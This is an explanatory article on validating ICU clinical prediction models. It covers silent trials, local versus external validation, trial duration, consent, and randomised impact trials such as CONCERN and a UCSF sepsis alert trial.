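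Reviewers can apply PROBAST leniently. Bakhit and colleagues rated five of the 13 kidney-injury studies they reviewed at low risk of bias, but four of those five did not report calibration, which is part of PROBAST's analysis domain. Reporting on missing data is also weak. Of the 84 validated studies that Rockenschaub and colleagues examined, 22 did not report how they handled it.

### Must a model work everywhere?

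Some researchers think a model should be shown to work in many hospitals, while others think it only needs to work where staff will use it.

Safety is one reason to test a model widely. If a model works in ten different hospitals, it probably relies on physiology rather than on one hospital's scanners or ordering habits. Good results at a single hospital can't establish this, as the asthma error in the pneumonia model and the clotting-time curves in Münster show.

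Leiden needed nine years to collect its 577 events. At the same event rate, an ICU with 300 annual admissions would have about 17 events a year and need almost six years to reach even 100. Such a unit could not retrain the model and could barely check its calibration, so it has to rely on tests at similar hospitals. Some models transfer well on average. One model for deep vein thrombosis, tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, predicted almost exactly as many clots as occurred overall, with a ratio of 1.02 (*External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*).

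Those who favour local validity reply that no number of outside tests, however good the average result, can guarantee that a model will work at the next hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* recommends that each hospital validate a model locally before using it, and questions journals' requirement that every new model come with an external validation. Authors can meet that requirement by choosing an outside dataset on which their model happens to do well.

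Rockenschaub and colleagues say that the test data should match the claim made for the model, so a model meant for Germany needs testing in a range of German hospitals. It may fail in poorer countries without being a bad model for Germany.

Results for the second version of the Epic model support the local side of this debate more than they first appear to. The AUROCs from the four health systems and from Dutta and colleagues' study were measured after local adjustment, so they show that the method for building the model works in several places. Only Tuttle and colleagues tested an unchanged model, and its hour-by-hour results were the weakest. A hospital considering the model should therefore check which version the published results are for, and test the version it would install.

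Wide testing and local testing serve different purposes, and a hospital should want both if it has the resources. Wide testing is the job of a developer who plans to sell the model to many hospitals, and its most useful result is the spread in performance between sites, which a single average hides. A hospital that builds a model for its own use can reasonably skip testing elsewhere if it tests the model on later patients and has checked for predictors that reflect local habits. Local testing is necessary in either case, because the alert threshold, event rate and number of alarms per shift all depend on the hospital.

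## What does running the model live but hidden from clinicians show?

Archived hospital records are tidier than the data a model receives at the bedside, because by the time researchers use them, late results have arrived, staff have corrected mistakes, and the software has filed each value under the time it belongs to. A silent trial runs the model on live data but hides its output from treating staff, so its errors don't affect patients' care. In the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026), ICU researchers call this a key first step towards clinical use, but very few published ICU models get that far.

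### How to run one

1. The developers freeze the model, including the code that prepares its data, the alarm threshold and any rule for muting repeated alarms.
2. They connect it to the live record and the bedside monitors. To check the connection, they first replay old data through it and compare the output with the model's original results.
3. They send the predictions to a secure server that nobody treating the patients can open.
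4. They log every prediction with its time, the model version and the exact inputs, including the missing ones. Each input needs two times, one for when staff measured it and one for when it reached the model.
5. Clinicians who have not seen the predictions decide which patients had the event, using a definition written in advance.
6. The developers compare the predictions with these outcomes and apply criteria they set before the first patient.

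The log should also record failures. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a logging standard that opens a record at the start of each calculation, so the log includes calculations that crash.

The criteria need numbers and a consequence for missing them. For a sepsis alarm in a 20-bed ICU, they might look like this:

| Measure | Example criterion | If the model misses it |
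|---|---|---|
| Predictions delivered on time | At least 98% | Repair the connection and repeat the trial |
| AUROC on live data | At most 0.02 below the archived data for the same patients | Find the inputs that differ, then repeat |
| Alarms per day | At most 10 | Raise the threshold and test it on new patients |
| Positive predictive value | At least 20% | Raise the threshold, or stop if the model then misses too many cases |
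| True alarms that come before the first treatment order | At least half | Stop |

The decision should rest on the uncertainty interval as well as the result. If 10 of 40 alarms are correct, the positive predictive value is 25%, but the interval runs from 14% to 40%, so the model may not meet the 20% criterion. If 100 of 400 are correct, the value is still 25%, but the interval runs from 21% to 29%, so the model passes.

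### How live data differ from archived data

If a nurse draws blood at 9:00 and the laboratory reports a high lactate at 10:30, the archive may file the result under 9:00. In a test on archived data, the model would then raise its alarm at about 9:00. If the patient's blood pressure collapsed at 11:00, the model would appear to give two hours' warning, but at the bedside it could have given only 30 minutes.

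Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured the effect of such differences, though not in an ICU. Their model predicted infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium, in adults admitted to the University of Michigan's hospital. It ran daily from July 2020 to June 2021 on 26,864 hospital stays, 188 of which led to an infection, and the treating staff did not see the scores. The researchers later extracted the archived data for the same stays and ran the model on it again.

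| Data | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive, 2019–20 | 0.778 | 0.163 |
| Archive, 2020–21 | 0.783 | 0.186 |
| Live, 2020–21 | 0.767 | 0.189 |

The live AUROC was 0.011 lower than the previous year's. The new patients were slightly easier to rank, which raised it by 0.005, but using live instead of archived data lowered it by 0.016. Ötles and colleagues attribute the drop to the data connection rather than to a change in patients or care. Their explanation is plausible but unproven, because with so few infections the drop could be due to chance.

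The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. It worsened mainly between the two years. Giving every patient the average risk of 0.7% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.007. The model's risk scores were therefore far too high to read as probabilities, although the researchers call its calibration fair.

The individual faults are more informative than the small change in AUROC. The model failed to run on 10 of the 356 days, and a fault in the hospital's feed of admissions and transfers delayed some of the data. The live and archived risks differed by more than 50 percentage points in only 46 stays, but 41 of these included many of the failed days. The model was effectively switched off for those patients for a week or more, which barely affected the overall AUROC.

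Of the model's 8,070 inputs, 20% differed between the live and archived versions on more than 1% of patient-days. Staff changed the start and end dates of drugs, and the laboratory renamed some results when a first finding led to further tests. Flags marking a result as abnormal could appear up to a day after the result. The two data systems also processed the same ward codes differently.

Of the differences between live and archived data, the one in drugs received over the previous 90 days hurt the model's performance most, though one would expect those records to be settled. When the researchers replaced these live values with archived ones, the AUROC for the first half of the trial rose from 0.769 to 0.787. The archive ran between a day and a week behind, so the live system had to fill the gap from another source. For current drugs, the team switched from orders to doses given, which staff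 record later but rarely change afterwards.

A silent trial can also reveal a change of units. If a laboratory switches creatinine from mg/dL to µmol/L, a normal value of 1.0 becomes 88, which a model built for mg/dL would treat as impossibly severe kidney failure. Tests on archived data may miss this problem because somebody may already have converted the values.

### An AUROC that fell to 0.50

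In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) found a much larger fault in a neural network tested at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The network reads ultrasound images of young children's swollen kidneys and predicts which are blocked and will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on test images from the original dataset. In the silent trial, on 523 sets of images from 150 children seen between August and December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, the same as chance, and at its fixed threshold it classified every kidney as blocked.

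The researchers first suspected that differences in the patients explained the model's poor performance, because the children in the silent trial were younger and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before passing them to the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

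That result came from the same images the team had used to find the fault, so they retrained the model on both datasets and ran a second silent trial on 711 new sets of images. The AUROC was 0.91 and sensitivity was 97%, but specificity was 54%, so the model still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that were not blocked. A visible trial of the first version would have exposed children to advice no better than guessing.

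### Old values and early alarms in an ICU

Noori and colleagues logged a live ICU model, BEACON, for 212 patients over 114 days at the University Hospital in Bern. BEACON warns of circulatory and respiratory failure. Staff saw the alerts, so this was not a silent trial, but the same logging in a silent trial would have exposed two of the model's faults.

One fault was that 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour after admission, when a doctor is usually at the bedside anyway. The hospital now withholds these alarms.

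Staff could not see the other fault. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 18% when the last lactate result was under two hours old and 1% when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned to treat an unrepeated test as a sign that staff were not worried. A doctor could easily read the falling score as a sign of recovery. The developers had looked for this effect offline and found only a small one, because their test left out the times when lactate or blood pressure was missing, which is when the last known value is likely to be old.

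### Does the alarm come before staff know?

An alarm has little value if staff are already treating the problem. The first Epic sepsis model performed close to chance before staff ordered a blood culture, and *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.47 for its predictions before any evidence of treatment planning. The paper also cites work on 42.9 million hospital stays in which models using only administrative data and records of staff activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, came close to the published performance of models using the full record.

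In a silent trial, the predictions can't influence staff, so the first order for a culture, a lactate test or an antibiotic shows when staff became suspicious on their own. This is harder to establish once alarms are visible. In Bern, staff ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen times. Some of those orders were probably responses to the alarm, while others may reflect a decline that staff had already noticed.

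This also complicates the comparison of Epic's two sepsis models by Wong and colleagues. Staff received alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently on the same patients. The study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. The new version may therefore have helped create some of the cases it correctly predicted. Sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, so the effect was probably small.

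### The Toronto ICU protocol

Some events are not clearly recorded, so there is nothing to compare the predictions with. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, faced this problem with a neural network that estimates the risk of deterioration from the monitor signals of children in a 42-bed ICU. They had trained it on cardiac arrests, but children deteriorate in many other ways. Some apparent false alarms might also have been emergencies that staff noticed and prevented.

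The protocol uses the judgement of medical trainees who work in the unit but don't treat its patients while taking part. A trainee goes to a bed, scans a code and enters an estimate of the child's risk. The screen shows the model's recent predictions only after the trainee has entered this estimate. The trainee then changes the latest prediction to a more sensible level if necessary and writes down the reason.

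The order matters because people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The researchers can measure how strongly the model influences trainees by comparing each trainee's two estimates. The first estimate is better for judging the model's accuracy, although the protocol also uses the corrected one. Neither estimate is an outcome, so if the trainee and the model disagree, only the child's later course can show which was right, and treatment may change that course.

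The paper describes the design and reports only tests of the computer system, not results from patients. Half of the data passed through the system within 4.6 seconds, but a tenth took more than 64 seconds. That delay would hardly matter for a warning given hours ahead, but it might matter for a cardiac arrest. The researchers also planned to log every breakdown and compare performance by the children's age and first language.

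Several of the Toronto researchers went on to join CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials, an international group developing guidance on silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that hospitals lack evidence about how AI performs locally and underuse silent trials. They want these trials to examine data security, fairness to local groups of patients, patients' own views and the choice of alarm thresholds, as well as accuracy. Choosing a threshold during the trial conflicts with freezing the model beforehand, so a team that chooses one then needs a second group of patients to test it. Kwong and colleagues used a second group to test their repaired model.

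### How long a trial must run

The usual minimum of 100 events applies to silent trials too. The time needed to collect them is

months = 100 / (admissions per month × share with the event × share of those events the model could have predicted)

A 20-bed ICU that is 80% full, with an average stay of five days, admits 20 × 0.8 × 365 / 5 = 1,168 patients a year, or about 97 a month. Its admission rate per bed is close to the Toronto unit's.

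| Event | Share of admissions | Share predictable | Usable events per month | Months to 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the ICU | 5.9% | 100% | 5.7 | 17 |
| Sepsis | 10% | 70% | 6.8 | 15 |
| Need for a vasopressor | 28.8% | 50% | 14.0 | 7 |

The figures for death and vasopressors come from a Florida hospital's 2018 and 2019 records, but the 10% for sepsis is an assumption. The shares in the third column allow for patients who already have sepsis or are already on the drug when the model makes its first prediction. These shares are also assumptions, although Wong and colleagues excluded 30% of sepsis cases at one hospital for a similar reason. The team should also wait about a month after the last discharge, because Ötles and colleagues found that staff make most corrections to the record within 30 days.

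Five such units together would have 100 deaths in under four months, but each would have only about 20, too few to check the model's calibration in that unit.

The Toronto protocol's six months would cover about 1,200 children. If 2% of them had a cardiac arrest, there would be 24 arrests, so the trainees' ratings are a practical way to get more information from the same period. Testing a model is easier when it predicts something every patient has, such as length of stay, because every completed stay supplies an outcome. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted length of stay for 1,052 heart patients' admissions in the first half of 2024.

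#### APRICOT-M and its ten deaths

In *APRICOT-Mamba* (Contreras, Silva and colleagues, 2023), the prospective sample was much smaller than the archived ones. The study's neural network, APRICOT-M, uses the last four hours of ICU data to predict the next four. It estimates the risk of death and the risk that a stable patient will become unstable, meaning they will need a ventilator, a vasopressor, continuous dialysis or a massive blood transfusion.

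| Test patients | Admissions | Deaths | AUROC for death | AUROC for becoming unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other hospitals | 101,827 | 5,716 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Same Florida hospital, later years | 15,940 | 942 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Same hospital, data collected in real time | 368 | 10 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

The last row covers 215 patients between May 2021 and October 2023. The AUROC was 0.98, but ten deaths are too few for detailed conclusions about the model's performance. If a model recognises nine of ten dying patients, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 55% to almost 100%. If it recognises 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%. The researchers couldn't compare age groups, sexes or races because some groups had no events.

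The AUROC for instability was the lowest of the three tests, and only 2% of the alarms were followed by instability within four hours. The figure rose to 45% when the researchers also counted alarms that came more than four hours before instability. These patients had long stays and often became unstable at some point, so many alarms would eventually have counted as correct under the looser rule.

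The hospital's system collected the data in real time, but the researchers retrieved them afterwards to run the model, so this was not a full silent trial either. The test covered new patients but did not show whether the model would have produced its predictions on time.

The sample was small partly because every patient or a legal representative had to give written consent. The study enrolled about 12 admissions a month, compared with about 660 a month in the hospital's 2018–19 data. At about 12 a month, the study would have taken 25 years to observe 100 deaths. Only 2.7% of enrolled patients died, compared with 5.9% in the earlier years, although they stayed twice as long and half of them received vasopressors. The death rate was lower partly because the study excluded patients who died within a day of recruitment.

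### What a silent trial leaves open

Good results in a silent trial do not mean the model will help patients, because nobody acted on its predictions and the outcomes are those of usual care. The pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as protective would have passed a silent trial, because patients with asthma would still have received their usual care.

Usual care can also make a model look worse than it is. Suppose it raises alarms for 100 patients, 30 of them deteriorate, and staff prevent deterioration in 20 of the others. The positive predictive value is 30%, although 50 patients were in danger. The 20 alarms were correct, but staff would have learned nothing new from them. Reviewers can look for such cases in the charts, as long as they don't know which patients had an alarm.

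*AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an intermediate outcome linked to the one that matters. For a sepsis alarm, this could be the time between the hidden alarm and the first antibiotic. If the alarm came first in 25 of 100 patients with sepsis, at most 25 could have received antibiotics sooner because of it. How many of them would have benefited depends on whether staff would have believed the alarm and whether earlier antibiotics would have changed the outcome. A trial that shows the prediction to staff has to test both.

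### Acting on a hidden prediction

A hidden model may give a patient a 90% risk of dying in the next few hours when nobody at the bedside seems worried. One view is that the researchers must then call the ward, because their information could save a life. *Transforming sepsis management* raises the related objection that randomised trials with a silent group withhold predictions that staff could act on. This strains equipoise, the genuine uncertainty about which option is better that justifies a trial.

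The argument against calling clinicians about a hidden model's alarms is that nobody yet knows whether its predictions are accurate. The kidney model in Toronto rated every kidney as blocked. If 14% of a model's alarms are correct, six of seven calls would send staff to a patient who doesn't need them, perhaps away from one who does. The calls would also change the outcomes the trial is meant to measure.

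Under a sensible protocol, researchers who happen to see a dangerous potassium result that nobody has treated should call at once, as anyone in the hospital should, but they should not call about a risk score alone. Researchers can avoid most of these dilemmas by not reading scores until the outcomes are known, but this is defensible only while the model's value is uncertain. An independent clinician should therefore review the results at fixed intervals and be able to end the trial early, either because the model is useless or because it is clearly finding patients whom staff miss. If trainees at the bedside, as in the Toronto protocol, think a child is in danger, they must tell the child's team, and the researchers should mark the case as no longer silent.

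### Should patients have to consent?

The main argument against requiring consent is that the trial doesn't change anyone's treatment. The research ethics board for the Toronto ICU protocol waived consent because the risk was minimal and the unit lacked the staff to ask every family. The kidney study also went ahead without written consent, and the boards overseeing the study by Wong and colleagues waived it as well. In APRICOT-M, asking each patient for consent left the researchers with a small and unrepresentative sample.

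Even if the medical risk is minimal, supporters of consent can reply that the trial copies sensitive records to a new system, that a company may profit from the result, and that many ICU patients are too ill to object. Of the 44 families who answered the kidney study's questionnaire, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Some of the others feared that it would replace contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about it. The question was about using AI openly, so the answers don't show what families think of a hidden test.

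On balance, waiving consent is reasonable for an ICU silent trial if the output is hidden, the data stay within the hospital and an ethics board has approved the plan. Notices in the unit and an easy opt-out would address part of the objection to a waiver, and would lose far fewer patients than requiring written consent. The clinicians who rate patients should each be asked for consent, because the trial also studies their judgement. In Toronto, the trainees volunteer and receive compensation.

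## Does showing the prediction to clinicians help patients?

After a silent trial comes an impact trial, in which staff see the predictions and can act on them. In the trials so far, staff who saw predictions have often acted sooner or followed protocols more closely, but patients have seldom had better outcomes.

### Why an accurate model may change nothing

*Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) describes an imaginary patient recovering from septic shock. An alert gives a risk above 50% that the patient will need a breathing tube within 48 hours, but a doctor goes to the bedside and finds the patient looking well. Even if the alert is right, staff have nothing new to do. Nurses already record vital signs every hour, nobody intubates a patient who is breathing comfortably, and extra tests would probably not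 change the doctor's mind. Vinnakota and colleagues call a prediction actionable if it prompts a definite step, soon enough to matter, that staff would not otherwise have taken.

Clinicians may also already know what the tool tells them. Another of their examples is software that flags a badly placed breathing tube on a chest X-ray, a problem doctors usually spot within minutes. Each alert gives them something to check but no new information, and the first wrong alert confirms their doubts about the tool.

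Clinicians may ignore the alerts. According to Vinnakota and colleagues, clinicians often override or ignore 70% to 80% of alerts. In a randomised trial of a rule-based sepsis tool in two ICUs, clinicians made little use of it and patients did not get treatment any sooner.

Finally, an alarm can direct treatment to the wrong patients, because the patients at highest risk do not always benefit most. Suppose treatment lowers one patient's risk of dying from 80% to 78% and another's from 30% to 15%. A model that ranks patients by risk would place the first above the second, even though the second would benefit more than seven times as much.

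Vinnakota and colleagues turn these problems into six questions for developers to answer before they build anything:

1. Can the team state the decision and the measure of success in one sentence?
2. Can it measure success soon enough, and reliably enough, to judge whether the decision was good?
3. Are clinicians uncertain about the decision, and could the model reduce that uncertainty?
4. Is there an action, available in time, that could plausibly improve the outcome?
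5. Would the alert prompt actions that staff would not take from the data they already have?
6. Will staff tolerate the expected number of useless alerts?

If any answer is not yes, the team should discuss the problem further or redefine it. The questions are sensible, but the paper is a perspective article and offers no evidence that models chosen this way do better in trials.

### From alarm to outcome

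A model has to pass through several steps before it helps anyone, and a study can measure each of them.

| Step | How it can fail | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm comes before staff suspect the problem | Treatment has already begun | Time from the alarm to the first related order, in a silent trial |
| A clinician sees the alarm | It appears in a record nobody has open | Share of alarms opened, and how quickly |
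| The clinician changes the plan | The clinician disagrees or has no useful option | Share of alarms followed by a change, compared with patients whose alarms stay hidden |
| The patient gets the treatment sooner | The pharmacy is slow or there is no free bed | Time from the alarm to the first dose or the transfer |
| The treatment helps | It comes too late, or does harm | Deaths, organ failure and length of stay in all patients, including those with false alarms |

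The number of patients a prediction can help shrinks at each step between the alarm and the outcome. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 ICU patients develop sepsis and the model raises an alarm for 60 of them. For 25 of those 60, the alarm comes before staff suspect sepsis. Staff see 20 of these early alarms in time and change the treatment in 12 cases. If earlier treatment saves one in 20 of those patients, the model prevents 0.6 deaths per 1,000 admissions. If 10% of all ICU patients would die without the model, a trial would need about 3.9 million patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

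Trials more often show an effect on what staff do than on deaths. A change in care is a good reason to continue evaluating a predictor, but it doesn't guarantee that patients will do better. In trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index, patients spent less time with low blood pressure but had no clear benefit to their kidneys.

### Testing advice on simulated patients

Researchers can use simulated patients to study how clinicians respond to bad advice without endangering anyone. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports the full experiment with 38 ICU physicians, including the 19 in the eye-tracking study. After seeing the AI's advice on fluid and noradrenaline for each simulated patient, the physicians also said whether they would stop a machine from carrying it out. Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe.

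The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The researchers' main figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts physicians who asked for a senior opinion. By that count, the physicians would have neither stopped nor questioned about six of the 76 unsafe recommendations. Requests for a senior opinion rose from 40% before the physicians saw any advice to 57% after unsafe advice.

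A researcher playing the nurse also tried up to three times, following a script, to change each physician's decision about one unsafe recommendation. Only two physicians, both junior, changed their decision, accepting the recommendation after first rejecting it.

Physicians can stop the machine and still be influenced by its advice. On average, their noradrenaline dose shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice, but fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice than after safe advice.

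These results probably overstate how well doctors would catch errors on a ward. The physicians had no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the tool prospectively. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which would be unusual for a real product. If only 20 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and physicians stopped safe and unsafe ones at the same rates as in the study, they would stop about 17 unsafe recommendations and 284 safe ones. Some refusals of safe advice would be reasonable, since the physicians' own initial doses varied widely, but a tool can't help patients when doctors reject its good advice.

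#### A Turing test for ventilator advice

Another preclinical test is whether clinicians can distinguish a model's treatment plans from those of real doctors. *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for testing the AI ventilator assistant, or AVA, this way. AVA recommends treatment for patients on a ventilator who have sepsis and acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs. The researchers plan to recruit 350 critical care clinicians from six US hospitals. Each will read nine cases based on real patients, with a treatment plan that comes at random from AVA or from the patient's actual clinicians, and guess its source.

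The researchers will use an equivalence test to check whether the clinicians' accuracy is close enough to guessing. An ordinary significance test could fail to find a difference just because there were too few answers. The clinicians will also rate how safe and appropriate each plan is.

Passing the test would show that AVA's plans look like usual care. The plans could still share the faults of usual care, and a better plan might fail because it looks odd. A rare but dangerous recommendation could also have little effect on the overall result, which combines 3,150 judgements, half of them on AVA's plans. The safety ratings may therefore be more informative than the guesses. Angeli Gazola and colleagues present the test as a preliminary signal before clinical evaluation, not as a replacement for it.

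### A few beds under supervision

The next step is to use the model on real patients at a small scale. This might mean six beds for a month, with trained staff and a senior clinician who sees every alarm and can step in. The aim is to learn how staff use the model and how it fails while few patients are exposed to it.

DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers studies at this stage. It asks researchers to report:

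- who should use the tool, for which patients and decisions, and how it fits into their work
- what training the users had and how their use changed with practice
- which version ran, and any changes to it during the study
- how often users followed the advice and how often they rejected it
- errors and malfunctions, and the harm they caused or could have caused
- how usable the staff found the tool

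Developers should expect to change the screen, the wording or the threshold at this stage, and should finish these changes before a trial begins. For example, if staff act on only 5 of 50 alarms, developers need to find out why before anyone pays for a trial.

Supervised use can't establish that a tool is safe. If no harm follows 50 alarms, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 6%. Supervised use can't measure a benefit either, because it includes too few patients and usually has no comparison group.

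### Choosing a comparison

There are four common ways to compare care with and without a model.

| Design | Who gets the alerts | Main remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Patient randomisation | Individual patients, chosen at random | Staff treat both groups and may apply what they learn from alerts to the control group |
| Cluster randomisation | Whole units or hospitals, chosen at random | With few units, the groups can differ by chance; patients and staff move between units |
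| Stepped-wedge | Every unit eventually, in random order | Patients with alerts are admitted later on average, so changes over time can look like effects |
| Before-and-after | Everyone from a certain date | Anything else that changed around that date can look like an effect |

Randomising individual patients gives the fairest groups but has the highest risk of contamination. After a month of sepsis alerts, a nurse may start to recognise the pattern that triggers them and ask for a lactate test in any patient who has it, including those in the control group. The control patients then do better than they would in a hospital without the model, so the trial underestimates the model's effect.

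Suppose 10% of patients die with usual care and 8% die with alerts. A trial needs about 3,200 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If the staff's new habits lower the control group's death rate to 9%, the trial needs about 12,200 per group. The model can also look better than it is if nurses spend more time with patients who have alerts and less with the others, because the control group then does worse than it would with usual care.

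Cluster randomisation reduces contamination because staff in control units don't see the alerts, but it makes each patient less informative. Patients in the same unit share its staff and routines, so their outcomes are somewhat alike. Statisticians allow for this with

effective sample = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

N is the number of patients, m is the number per unit, and ρ (rho) is the share of the variation in outcomes that is due to differences between units. With 61,000 patients in 74 units and a ρ of only 0.005, the trial provides about as much information as one that randomised 12,000 patients individually.

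A stepped-wedge trial suits a hospital that intends to install the model everywhere. The analysis must adjust for calendar time, or a mild winter late in the trial would look like a benefit of the model. Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*, planned such a trial for a system that records vital signs and calculates a risk score. They note that most earlier studies of such systems compared outcomes before and after installation, and that other events at the same time may strongly confound those comparisons.

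### What ten randomised trials found

*Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) searched up to November 2025 for randomised trials of tools meant to influence decisions in real time. It found ten trials with about 100,000 patients. Five tested AI and five tested other computerised decision support. Eight improved at least one measure of care, such as how early staff recognised deterioration or how closely they followed a protocol. Two reported fewer deaths, but most showed no consistent effect on patients' outcomes.

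A trial that reports many measures can easily show improvement in at least one, but eight trials out of ten did so, which is far more than chance would produce. However, the process improvements did little for patients. It is also hard to tell why some tools worked and others didn't, because the trials often didn't report where the training data came from, which version of the algorithm ran, or how clinicians used its output.

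CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for reporting trials, includes items on how the trial handled poor-quality input data and what errors the algorithm made. A 2022 review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in health care found none that met all of the checklist's requirements.

According to Munoz and colleagues, one of the two trials with fewer deaths tested a sepsis prediction model and the other tested a machine-learning early warning system. Two well-known trials fit these descriptions.

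#### The sepsis trial with 142 patients

The sepsis trial took place in two ICUs at the University of California, San Francisco, between December 2016 and February 2017. Software randomly assigned each patient to one of two groups. In the alert group, the charge nurse, who runs the shift, got a phone call whenever the model's risk score passed 80 out of 100. The nurse then checked the patient for sepsis in the usual way. The hospital's existing rule-based sepsis detector monitored patients in both groups.

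Six of the 67 patients in the alert group died in hospital (9%), compared with 16 of 75 in the control group (21%). The average hospital stay was 10.3 days with alerts and 13.0 days without.

There is reason to doubt that the effect is this large. The researchers used one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit and halve the p-value. With the usual two-sided test, the p-value for length of stay, the main outcome, would be 0.084 instead of 0.042 and no longer significant. The risk ratio for death is 0.42, with a two-sided confidence interval from about 0.17 to 1.01. One more death in the alert group would have raised the two-sided p-value from 0.035 to 0.07.

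The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Only 31 of the 67 patients in the alert group (46%) received antibiotics. If the alerts worked by speeding up treatment, the whole reduction of 12 deaths per 100 patients would have to come from this 46%. Giving them antibiotics and taking cultures nearly three hours earlier would have had to save about one in four of them.

Staff knew which patients had alerts and may therefore have watched them more closely. The algorithm's maker, Dascena, employed two of the five researchers and funded the research of the other three. The result justified a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that the algorithm saves lives.

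#### CONCERN and the nurses' notes

The early warning system is probably CONCERN, which uses how nurses document their work to predict whether a patient will deteriorate within 24 hours. Nurses who are worried about a patient tend to take extra measurements and write extra notes. The model turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, which nurses and doctors can see.

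The inputs are care-process variables, which can be a serious fault when the alarm goes to the person who made the entries. Here, the doctor may not know that the nurse is worried, so passing the worry on can be useful. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, explains that the system would not work without nurses' judgement. However, it may miss patients on a shift when nurses are too busy to write extra notes.

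Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomised 74 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States, 37 to show the icon and 37 to usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients with do-not-resuscitate orders. The original protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, described a comparison of three phases over time, which would have been more open to confounding.

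| First event in the stay | With CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86–0.99) |
| Unplanned transfer to the ICU | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09–1.43) |

This is much stronger evidence than the San Francisco trial, but three features make the effect on deaths uncertain.

The table counts a death only if it was the patient's first bad event. A patient who developed sepsis and died a week later appears under sepsis. If one in ten of the sepsis patients died, about 150 deaths would be missing from each group, compared with 181 counted in the CONCERN group. Unplanned ICU transfers could also hide deaths. The CONCERN group had 58 more transfers than the roughly 447 expected at the usual-care rate. Even if all 58 of those patients had died, the group's death rate would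 have been 0.72%, still below the 0.95% with usual care. The extra transfers can't account for the whole difference, but a count of all deaths in each group would be a better measure.

Only 21 of the 74 units were ICUs, and 12 of these were in the usual-care group, so more deaths would be expected there even if the system had no effect. NEJM Journal Watch reports death rates of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% without it, and calculates that the system must be used for 250 patients to prevent one death. The adjusted hazard ratio, which accounts for time in the ICU, suggests a number closer to 300.

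Patients also moved between units. Rossetti and colleagues assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. If a patient moved from a CONCERN unit to a usual-care unit and died there, the death would therefore count under usual care, even if the alerts had already changed the patient's treatment.

Rossetti and colleagues report an 11.2% reduction in length of stay, but their adjusted ratio of 0.914 and their average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both correspond to a reduction of 8.6%.

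If CONCERN is one of the review's ten trials, it supplied about three fifths of the 100,000 patients. Most of its units were ordinary wards, so the review would then provide less evidence about intensive care than its patient total suggests.

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2025) includes the reporting checklist for the journal version of the trial. The checklist combines CONSORT with its extensions for AI, cluster and pragmatic trials.

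### Sepsis alerts without a randomised control group

Hospitals have installed several sepsis models and studied the results without randomisation. One of the best known is TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, which researchers followed prospectively at five sites. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths, organ failure and length of stay fell when a clinician confirmed the alert.

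Relying on how quickly doctors confirmed alerts weakens the evidence that the model helps patients. A doctor is more likely to confirm an alert quickly if the patient has an obvious infection, the ward is quiet, or the doctor is generally careful. Each of these could improve the outcome without any help from the model. Researchers can adjust for how ill the patients were, but medical records contain little information about how busy or careful the doctor was.

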